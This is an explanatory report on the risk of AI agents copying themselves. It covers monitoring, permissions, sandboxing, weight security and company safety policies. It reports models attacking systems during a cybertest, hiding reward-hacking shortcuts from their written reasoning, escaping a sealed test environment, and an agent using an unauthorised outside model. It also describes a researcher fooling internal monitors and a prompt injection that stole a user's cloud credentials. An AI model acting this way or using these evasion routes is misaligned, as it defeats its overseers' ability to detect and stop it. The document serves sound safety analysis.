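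Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the lower attack rates of Anthropic's later models to better alignment, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet.

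According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The two organisations published their analyses of the incident on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

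There is some direct evidence that training can help. In its September work, Anthropic found that adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of that training. The model may have learned to respect limits, to recognise when someone is checking, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations only with tests that models can't tell from real work.

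The improvement also depends on where a test starts. Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the 100 simulated exercises. But when Järviniemi and colleagues put it into the middle of the original incident, with the attack already under way, it frequently continued, as did Opus 5. Training seems to have done more to keep these models from starting something harmful than to make them stop once it is under way. An agent that inherits notes from an earlier copy could also be starting partway through something harmful.

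Real incidents of this severity are rare by one count. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from its own testing and training, and found signs of internet access in 9.2 million. It found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs. In the institute's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. An average over millions of mostly easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it is stuck on a hard task and can reach the internet. Even at Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, or one run in 300, a company that ran a thousand such tasks a day could expect about three attempts daily.

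## What can monitoring catch?

Monitoring means watching what an agent does so that people or software can stop it. A monitor can look for patterns of action, rather than sorting text by subject as a content filter does. Examples include a very large file leaving the network, several new accounts in a day, or unexplained spending on computing.

The theatre's booking agent normally rents one small server and copies a little code to it. Suppose it instead rents a machine with data-centre chips and sends it 119 gigabytes of files, the size of the model that GPT-5.4 had to install in the Palisade tests. Every command could come from a manual, but a theatre has no use for such a machine, so a simple limit on spending or file size would raise an alarm. The same limit would be useless at a company that installs AI models for its customers, because routine work would set it off all day. Monitoring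 can therefore work even when dangerous content can't be separated from ordinary content, but someone has to know what is normal for each job.

### Who watches what

Action logs record the commands an agent runs, the files it opens, the machines it contacts and the money it spends. The business using the agent can keep these logs if it runs the harness, and its cloud provider has separate records of traffic and bills. The Alibaba-linked researchers learned from one such record, a firewall alert, that their agent was mining cryptocurrency.

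The model's supplier can also compare sessions across an account, so it may notice a replication job that someone has split into harmless-looking requests. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, lists monitoring and account enforcement among the safeguards that apply after launch. A customer can avoid having their sessions compared by spreading the work over several accounts or suppliers. The customer's cloud provider and bank may then hold the missing evidence, but neither sees what the customer asked the model to do.

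A third kind of monitoring reads the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that this could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. They used one model to read another's reasoning and look for cheating on programming tasks. The monitoring model could be the weaker of the two, as when GPT-4o successfully monitored o3-mini. The supplier is usually best placed to do this, because customers often see only a summary of the reasoning.

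Human reviewers, who work for the supplier or the business using the agent, then decide what to do about the alarms, but they are much slower than software. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to a case at OpenAI in which an agent had reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In the Palisade demonstration, a model made a chain of three copies in about the same time.

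The delay matters less when people can undo the damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action before it takes effect, and it assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. If an agent changes code without permission, a reviewer can restore the old version the next morning, but if it has sent its weights to an unknown server, the reviewer learns what happened and can't get them back. Monitoring is also common in control protocols, which are procedures meant to keep an untrusted model's work safe.

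### Ten harmful sessions in ten million

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a company handles 10 million sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it will catch about 10 harmful sessions (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and raise about 10,000 false alarms (9,999,990 × 0.001), so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

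If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, the company needs about 1,670 hours of review a day, which would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. They would spend nearly all their time clearing honest customers, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 500 false alarms may well dismiss a real one. Improving the detection rate would hardly help because the monitor already catches almost everything. To make even half of the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

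Two cheaper improvements are to have a slower, more careful model check every alarm before a person sees it, and to watch a smaller group of sessions in which harm is more common, such as those that can reach the machines holding the weights. The table is based on two assumptions: the second check keeps 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, and one in 10,000 of the sessions that can reach those machines is harmful.

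| Arrangement | Sessions a day | Harmful sessions | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, all sessions | 10,000,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| The same monitor with a second check | 10,000,000 | 10 | 9.4 | 100 | 9% |
| One monitor, only sessions near the weights | 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |

A few people could review the alarms in the second and third rows. But the estimate in the second row is optimistic, because when one model flags an honest session, another often will too.

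False alarms also limit what a company can safely automate. If the first monitor closed accounts automatically, it would shut out about 10,000 honest customers a day to stop 10 dangerous ones. Pausing a single action until the customer confirms it is much less disruptive, but it doesn't help when the customer wants the copy. Near the weights, where a mistake may be permanent and there are only ten false alarms a day, it makes sense to block first and investigate afterwards.

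The 99% in this example is also generous, and a real company would struggle to measure its own figure because it has few confirmed cases to test against. Wiblin (2026) describes testing the monitor on invented examples of misconduct and counting how many it flags. This also tests whether a model will report on another copy of itself, which matters because AI companies generally use their own models as monitors. As of May 2026, the companies were not running such tests at scale. A good score would show only that the monitor catches the kinds of misconduct the testers thought of.

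### Tests inside the companies

In early 2026 METR, the evaluator that had proposed the 2023 replication tests, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether agents working there could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), published in May, found that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a priority.

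Wiblin puts a minimal deployment at roughly enough computing power to run one copy of a leading model. An agent could start one because it often inherits the permissions of the employee using it, including permission to start jobs in the cloud, and some of those jobs ran outside the monitoring system. It would probably do so to finish a task. In one case Wiblin describes, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to use a particular older model, but the account it had been given had run out of credit. Claude found a free model online and used that instead, which would look like a visit to a website in a log.

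METR also tested the monitors directly. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, and he disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But Rein could plan in private, and METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been reading his notes. METR found that the most advanced models could not manage long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which made them less able to plan in private. It concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time.

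According to Wiblin, Rein estimated that the monitoring would probably miss any particular rogue action but would catch a misaligned model within days, or at most weeks. Both can be true because a rogue deployment takes many actions. If monitors catch only 5% of suspicious actions, for example, the chance that they catch at least one of 60 is about 95% (1 − 0.95^60). But this calculation assumes that each action has an independent chance of being caught. A model working in a part of the system that nobody monitors could take any number of actions without setting off an alarm.

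Much of the protection came from the models' poor judgement. They encoded suspicious commands in ways that made the commands more noticeable, and gave incoherent excuses. When Rein wrote out 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that wouldn't, the company's best models could barely tell them apart. Opus 4.7 showed the same weakness outside the monitoring tests. Given $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could, it earned nothing in any of four runs, so an agent like it would find it hard to pay for its own servers.

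These findings apply to the models of early 2026, and METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

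Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but outsiders can't check this because the supporting examples appear only in the unpublished version of the report. The review was lighter than the May study, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test its systems. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks.

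The problem extends beyond Anthropic. A METR pilot exercise found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Some failures happen because no monitor was running, not because a model evaded one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz lists among the document's disclosures an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's headline refers to a similar lapse in a different safeguard. For eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, so those classifiers would have caught nothing in them, however accurate they were.

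### When the reasoning leaves things out

METR's reassurance depends heavily on models writing down what they are planning. Training can weaken that evidence, as a mistake at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut means getting a good grade without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the test. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning it.

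*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report showing that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the run by its language would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

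The silent share alone understates the increase in silent shortcuts, because shortcuts overall seem to have become more common. If their number rose by the same 26% as the features associated with cheating, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. This estimate is rough because those features are not a count of confirmed cases.

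In a comparison run, Google hid the reasoning from the grading process. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and was not part of any model Google sells, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

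OpenAI's 2025 experiments had suggested the same thing. Training agents on a reasoning monitor's verdicts improved them at first, when the pressure was light. Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that under enough pressure, models learned to hide their intentions. He advises never training a model against the signal used to catch it. Google's case shows that a developer can break this rule by accident. The four companies in METR's May study had said that they did not intentionally train reasoning to look legible, but that doesn't rule out doing so unintentionally. Anthropic's August report also disclosed that some of its models' reasoning had been exposed to grading pressure.

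Models may also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist. A developer could therefore have been relying on a model's reasoning without knowing how easily the model could keep something out of it.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. Even at the end of Google's faulty run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, and a plan for replication needs many more decisions than a shortcut on a test. But finding a confession in the reasoning is much stronger evidence than finding none. Reasoning that sounds sincere can also mislead a monitor. A monitor that believed what Mythos 5 wrote about a simulated internet would have concluded that the agent was doing its exercise. Monitors have to check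 the actions against something the model didn't write, such as a network log. Rein argues that companies should treat everything an agent produces as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other critical security system.

### How conspicuous is a copy?

Copying a large model's weights should be easy to notice. At roughly one byte per parameter, as in the Palisade tests, a trillion-parameter model would be about a terabyte, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours. The developer knows which machines hold the weights, and there is little reason for those machines to send that much data to an outside address.

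The copy is also easy to notice after it arrives, because it needs expensive chips that somebody is billed for. Wiblin describes how an agent hiding a rogue deployment would have to deal with cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring at the same time. If an investigation began, all of those records would have to agree with one another. This is a strong argument about a leading company's largest models, provided that somebody at the company is checking the records.

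This argument is much weaker for small models. At one byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes and crosses the same connection in about a minute. Businesses make larger backups every night. A cloud provider learns little from seeing model weights arrive on a rented server, because its customers install open-weight models all the time. When the model was a public download, no developer is watching the original.

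A rogue deployment inside an AI company might not involve an outgoing transfer, because the weights and chips are already there. One extra copy among thousands of legitimate jobs also adds very little to the computing bill. Monitoring would have to look for a job that no employee can account for, which the company can find only if it keeps a reliable record of who started each job.

If a worm is built on a small model, its break-in attempts are likely to be more noticeable than the model file. But any traces they leave are on the victims' computers, so network operators and security firms have the best chance of noticing them.

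## What can permissions, isolation and secured weights prevent?

Limits on access can block most routes to replication, even if nobody recognises dangerous content or notices that anything is wrong. An agent can't copy files to a server that its network blocks, whether it is following a criminal's orders or trying too hard to finish a job. But people sometimes set the limits wrongly, or approve exceptions without reading them. The limits also interfere with legitimate work, which gives companies a reason to loosen them.

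### One job under several limits

The main principle is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task needs. Six cyber agencies from five countries recommend it in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They also advise organisations to isolate agents from other systems and to replace permanent passwords and keys with ones that expire when the job ends. They say a person should approve certain actions in advance, such as sending data out of the network.

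Suppose a technician runs the theatre's booking agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the theatre's real ones, and deletes the machine afterwards. The agent can contact only the cloud provider and a package library. Its key controls one small server and expires that evening. The cloud account is capped at $30 a month, and the page can't go live until the manager approves it.

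The agent can still write the page, copy it across, install the right package and add the script that restarts the service. Suppose that partway through, it tries to install an open-weight model and a copy of its harness on another machine.

| Step of replication | Limit in the way | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Get money and accounts | $30 cap, and no access to the theatre's email or bank | Misuse of up to $30 a month |
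| Get computing power | The key controls one small server | A second key that someone left within reach |
| Move files | The agent can reach only two services | Anything those two services allow |
| Set up the model | The small server has no suitable chip | A very small, slow model |
| Keep it running | The key expires and the virtual machine disappears | Whatever the agent left on the booking server |

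The limit on addresses also stops the agent from breaking into a stranger's machine, as the agents did in the Palisade tests. The safeguard in the last row is the weakest, because the booking server has to stay on after the agent has finished and the agent has a good reason to write a script that restarts programs there. An expired key keeps the agent from coming back but doesn't remove what it installed, so the technician should check the server before the manager approves the page.

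The agent must not be able to change its own limits. The six agencies advise organisations to stop agents from altering their own privileges, and to let the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval. In one of their examples, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change files anywhere. A dishonest employee asks it to apply a patch and also clear the firewall's logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

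Least privilege is easy to apply to a booking page, because the technician can list in advance what the job requires. It is harder to apply to an agent that has to work out its own method. In their draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), at the US standards agency NIST, raise the open question of how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also propose a project on giving agents their own identities, so that a company can tell an agent's actions from an employee's and trace them to whoever authorised them. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. US companies have general advice on limiting agents, but NIST's detailed guide to agent identity is still being planned.

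An agent's owner can't set every limit that matters. The agent that tampered with a gym's booking system could not undo its removal of the other customer, according to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). A network limit would not have helped, because the agent needed access to the gym's system to do its job. Only the gym could have stopped one customer's agent from changing another customer's place.

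### Approving without reading

Human approval is a weaker limit than it sounds, because people get used to clicking "yes". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests. In August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

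Most of the requests were probably harmless, so those rates don't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people notice a harmful one. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and the testers weren't told what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

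The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automated check. But neither point easily explains why the testers did so much worse later in a session. A replicating agent would make many requests, and its user would probably be least attentive near the end.

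Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips approval requests, which removes the limit altogether. When Claude does ask for approval, users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Approval seems to work better when people face a few decisions they can understand. For example, the theatre's manager can sensibly decide whether the booking page should go live, but not whether a particular shell command is safe.

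The automated check uses a second model to review each risky command before it runs. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to the testers. The check compares the command with what the user asked for, rather than looking for a dangerous subject. This suits replication much better than a content filter does, because renting a server is fine if the user wanted one and suspicious otherwise. The second model also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

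In Anthropic's March tests, it still missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had tried to exceed its instructions. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A check based on the user's wishes also offers little protection if the user wants the agent to replicate.

### Gaps in isolation

Isolation limits what an agent can do without relying on anyone's judgement at the time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes running Claude Code in a sandbox, software that restricts which files and networks a program can use. Inside the sandbox, the agent can change files in its own workspace but has no network access unless someone allows it. The sandbox ruled out many harmful actions, so Claude Code could make 84% fewer approval requests.

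In a February 2026 security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included routine steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The company's classifiers had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outside address, or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them, would have stopped the theft every time. An agent would need credentials like these to rent machines for its copies.

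A list of approved network addresses can still let data leak. Anthropic's office assistant, Claude Cowork, runs its commands in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher hid instructions in a file, along with a key to a different Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

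Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there. The theatre's agent has the same problem, because it can reach its cloud provider and anyone who slipped it the key to another account could have it rent a machine on that account. Anthropic's solution was to allow only requests that carry the session's own key.

The tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 failed for a simpler reason. The misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Axios names the testing partner as Irregular, a security company. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, its chief executive co-wrote a report on that subject with the research organisation RAND, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistake.

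In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks testing partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to keep the keys to the model outside that environment. Prompts should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet.

A second barrier can greatly reduce the number of exposed runs if it fails independently of the first. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs after the incidents. If people misconfigured one run in a thousand, about 141 of those runs would be exposed. A second barrier that failed just as rarely, and independently, would cut the expected number to about 0.14. But if the same people set up both barriers and wrongly believed that the test needed internet access, they would open both.

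Access limits can fail even when they are configured correctly. In a separate incident at OpenAI, models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Access limits are therefore much more dependable against an ordinary agent than against one that is very good at finding software flaws.

### Keeping private weights private

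A company that keeps its model's weights private has to guard against theft and self-exfiltration, in which the model itself tries to get its weights out. Many of the same measures help against both, because the model has to use the same network and accounts as a human thief.

Anthropic listed some of its security controls in February 2026. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, and people with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Systems holding sensitive material reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the password or key is valid. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave these systems, which makes a theft slower and easier to notice.

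If the limit is 100 megabytes an hour, sending a terabyte (a million megabytes) would take 10,000 hours, or about 417 days. The table compares this with an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second.

| What leaves | Size | At one gigabit per second | At 100 megabytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes | 417 days |
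| Model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 22.5 days |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each | 8 gigabytes | 1 minute | 3.3 days |
| Harness, instructions and notes | 1 megabyte | Under a second | 36 seconds |

With the limit, stealing the largest model would take over a year instead of an afternoon, which gives the company plenty of time to discover the theft. A thief could go faster by compressing the weights or using several exits at once. Someone who compressed a terabyte of weights to a quarter of its size and used four exits would need about 26 days.

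The limit also has to leave room for ordinary traffic. At about four bytes per token, 100 megabytes is 25 million tokens, which may be plenty for a research cluster but too little for machines that answer customers all day. At 10 gigabytes an hour, those machines could send out a terabyte in about four days. A tight limit therefore works best on machines that store weights and have little else to send. It can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights.

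### How secure the leading companies are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that Irregular's chief executive co-wrote, sets out five security levels based on 38 ways of attacking a company and on how capable the attackers are. A company at level 1 can withstand amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, which are mostly government agencies, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

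Outside estimates put the leading companies near the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from spring 2026, puts them at roughly level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, places them slightly lower, saying that most are finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and perhaps a few are starting on level 4. Both estimates are judgements based on limited public information. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology also finds that current best practice does not reach level 5.

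Anthropic's description of its own security is broadly consistent with this. In February the company said it aimed to protect its most capable models against most non-state attackers. It did not claim to stop determined state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

An AI agent working inside the company could easily fit that definition. If it runs experiments with an employee's permissions, it may have lasting access to the machines that process the weights. So protection that is adequate against criminals may not stop a capable model from exfiltrating itself. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should strengthen protection around internal models first, because these may be the most capable and can lack the public versions' safeguards.

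Anthropic has tightened its security since February. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to the weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a July 2027 target for most of a longer list of improvements. But in the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, so the most capable agents may arrive before the improvements are finished.

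The strictest option is to cut the machines off from outside networks completely. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes lacked the matching physical security, so they are more a test of whether people could work this way than a finished defence.

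### Replication without weights

An agent built on a private model can copy its harness, instructions and memory (the notes it has kept) to another machine, but not the model itself. The new copy then rents the same model through an account with the company that owns it, as any customer would.

This avoids two obstacles to ordinary replication. The model runs in the company's data centre, so the new machine can be a very cheap server without a powerful chip. The files are also tiny. A transfer limit that holds up a large model for over a year would delay a megabyte of instructions by 36 seconds, and the company's protection of its weights would make no difference.

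But every copy depends on an account, which the company can close. A spending cap limits the copies even before anyone notices them. If an account can spend $50 a day, ten copies sharing it have $5 each, so the agent gains no extra thinking time by copying itself. To grow, it has to get more accounts, either by passing identity checks and finding money or by stealing other customers' keys.

Keeping the agent's own key out of its reach is therefore one of the most useful precautions. The agent sends its requests to a separate program, which adds the key and passes them on. If the agent copies all its files to another machine, the copy has no key and can't use the model. The separate program must accept requests only from the original machine, or the copy could use the program too.

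Closing an account can stop misuse quickly once the developer learns of it, as a case involving people shows. The Next Web reported that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors never had the weights, so they lost access when Anthropic acted. An agent in their position would also have lost access to its model, but it could have done a lot in those two weeks.

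An agent could prepare for this by renting models from several companies, so that no single company could shut down all the copies. It could also switch to an open-weight model when its account closed. The copies would then need suitable chips again, but they would no longer depend on any company's permission to use the model.

### What the limits cost

Some limits barely inconvenience the customer. The theatre's agent never needs a second server, so denying it one doesn't affect the theatre. The Claude Code sandbox even made the agent more convenient, because users had fewer permission requests to answer.

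Other limits stop the agent from doing work the customer is paying for. If the technician forgets to approve the package library, the agent can't install the missing package and somebody has to do it by hand. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need access to the network or to the user's own computer. Among business customers who had adopted the automated check, people using it completed about 25% more code changes. This was not a controlled experiment, and the most productive programmers may have been the most eager to use the check, but the result helps explain why companies want fewer interruptions.

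Isolation can also make monitoring harder. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing. Administrators can collect records afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as watching live.

The six cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to prioritise containment over efficiency. AI companies have moved far from this advice. Anthropic wrote in May that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access was now routine and made its developers more productive. It argues that better safeguards have made failures less likely, while the benefits lost by not using agents have grown. This argument is reasonable when people can repair the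 damage, such as an hour-long service outage, but it is much weaker for access to the weights, because nobody can undo a leak.

The conflict is hardest to avoid with agents that help develop AI. An agent that trains models has to start jobs on powerful chips, and it could use the same access to run unauthorised copies. The company can't remove that access without giving up the agent's help. It can narrow the access, for example by having the agent submit its code to a separate service that loads the weights, so that the agent never holds a key to the files. But the submitted code could copy the weights, so the company would have to review it before running it. An agent can write code much faster than a person can read it, so in practice another model would have to do most of the reviewing.

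## How do company policies, release decisions and laws restrict such systems?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have safety policies that tie particular safeguards to a model's knowledge of weapons. All three once had similar rules for autonomous replication but later dropped them. Their policies now address autonomy mainly through thresholds for AI research, hacking and sabotage, which cover only some routes to replication. Laws in California and the European Union also require companies to assess the risk of losing control of a model, but leave most release decisions to the companies.

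### What triggers action

In all three policies, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it thinks a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and describes the safeguards it will apply to models that reach it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets its first weapons threshold at models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users who need the blocked material. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and tightens security around the model weights.

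Anthropic's nearest threshold for autonomy applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. To meet it, a system must also be autonomous enough, and good enough at concealment, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with a lasting effect on the odds of a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to publicly describe these systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the remaining risk. It recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

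OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for each of three "tracked" categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. At the Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research, and a lower one for models that are good at evading oversight. The table compares each company's first weapons threshold with its threshold closest to autonomy.

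| Company | Weapons threshold | Main safeguards | Closest threshold for autonomy | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Classifiers, vetted exemptions, security | Access, autonomy and concealment sufficient for serious sabotage | Published risk assessment |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices making known weapons | Protection against misuse before release, security | As useful as giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant | Security |
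| Google | Extra help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Review of safeguards before release, security | Enough stealth that Google can't rule out loss of human control | Periodic risk assessment, and monitoring if needed |

The weapons safeguards mostly act on what users ask and what the model answers, while the autonomy measures are mostly assessments and security. Much of this difference is probably because a classifier can look for questions about pathogens but has nothing comparable to look for when an agent installs a program on a server.

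### How replication left the lists

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for its third, stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3. According to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with British government guidance, a model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks. It passed a task if it succeeded in one attempt out of ten. IAPS objected that such a score was hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

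The objection is fair, because a model could meet this standard and still be far from replicating. Anthropic's early-warning test had five tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. A model could reach the warning line by succeeding once in ten attempts on each of three tasks and always failing the other two. Assuming independent attempts, it would complete those three tasks in a row about once in a thousand tries (0.1^3). A contributor to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum discussion of the policy, concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its original threshold at that stage but may have chosen a bad warning test.

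In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since decided that replication ability, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3.

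Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has no replication threshold, and the July version mentions replication only in its history of changes. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said that preset thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. None of these reasons refers to replication. Anthropic has explained why replication stopped being a trigger, but its announcement does not explain why the company also removed the checkpoint.

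OpenAI made a similar change. Under its first framework, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Replication came under a tracked category called "model autonomy". In April 2025, OpenAI split that category into three. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category and made long-range autonomy and replication "research categories", which it studies but which don't block a release by themselves.

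OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it moved replication out of its tracked categories because its account of how the harm would come about was not mature enough. The entry for replication lists one possible response, making it a tracked category again, but gives no test score that would prompt this.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set its autonomy threshold at a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain extra copies on hardware it rented. Google removed this threshold nine months later. According to the 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, a new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. For deliberate misuse, Google thought that autonomy called for no extra safeguards on release and only about level 2 on RAND's five-level security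 scale.

Google has since extended the misalignment section to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, and expanded safety reviews to include large internal deployments (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The framework's 2026 version states that its security measures also protect against a model exfiltrating itself.

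### Do the broader thresholds cover it?

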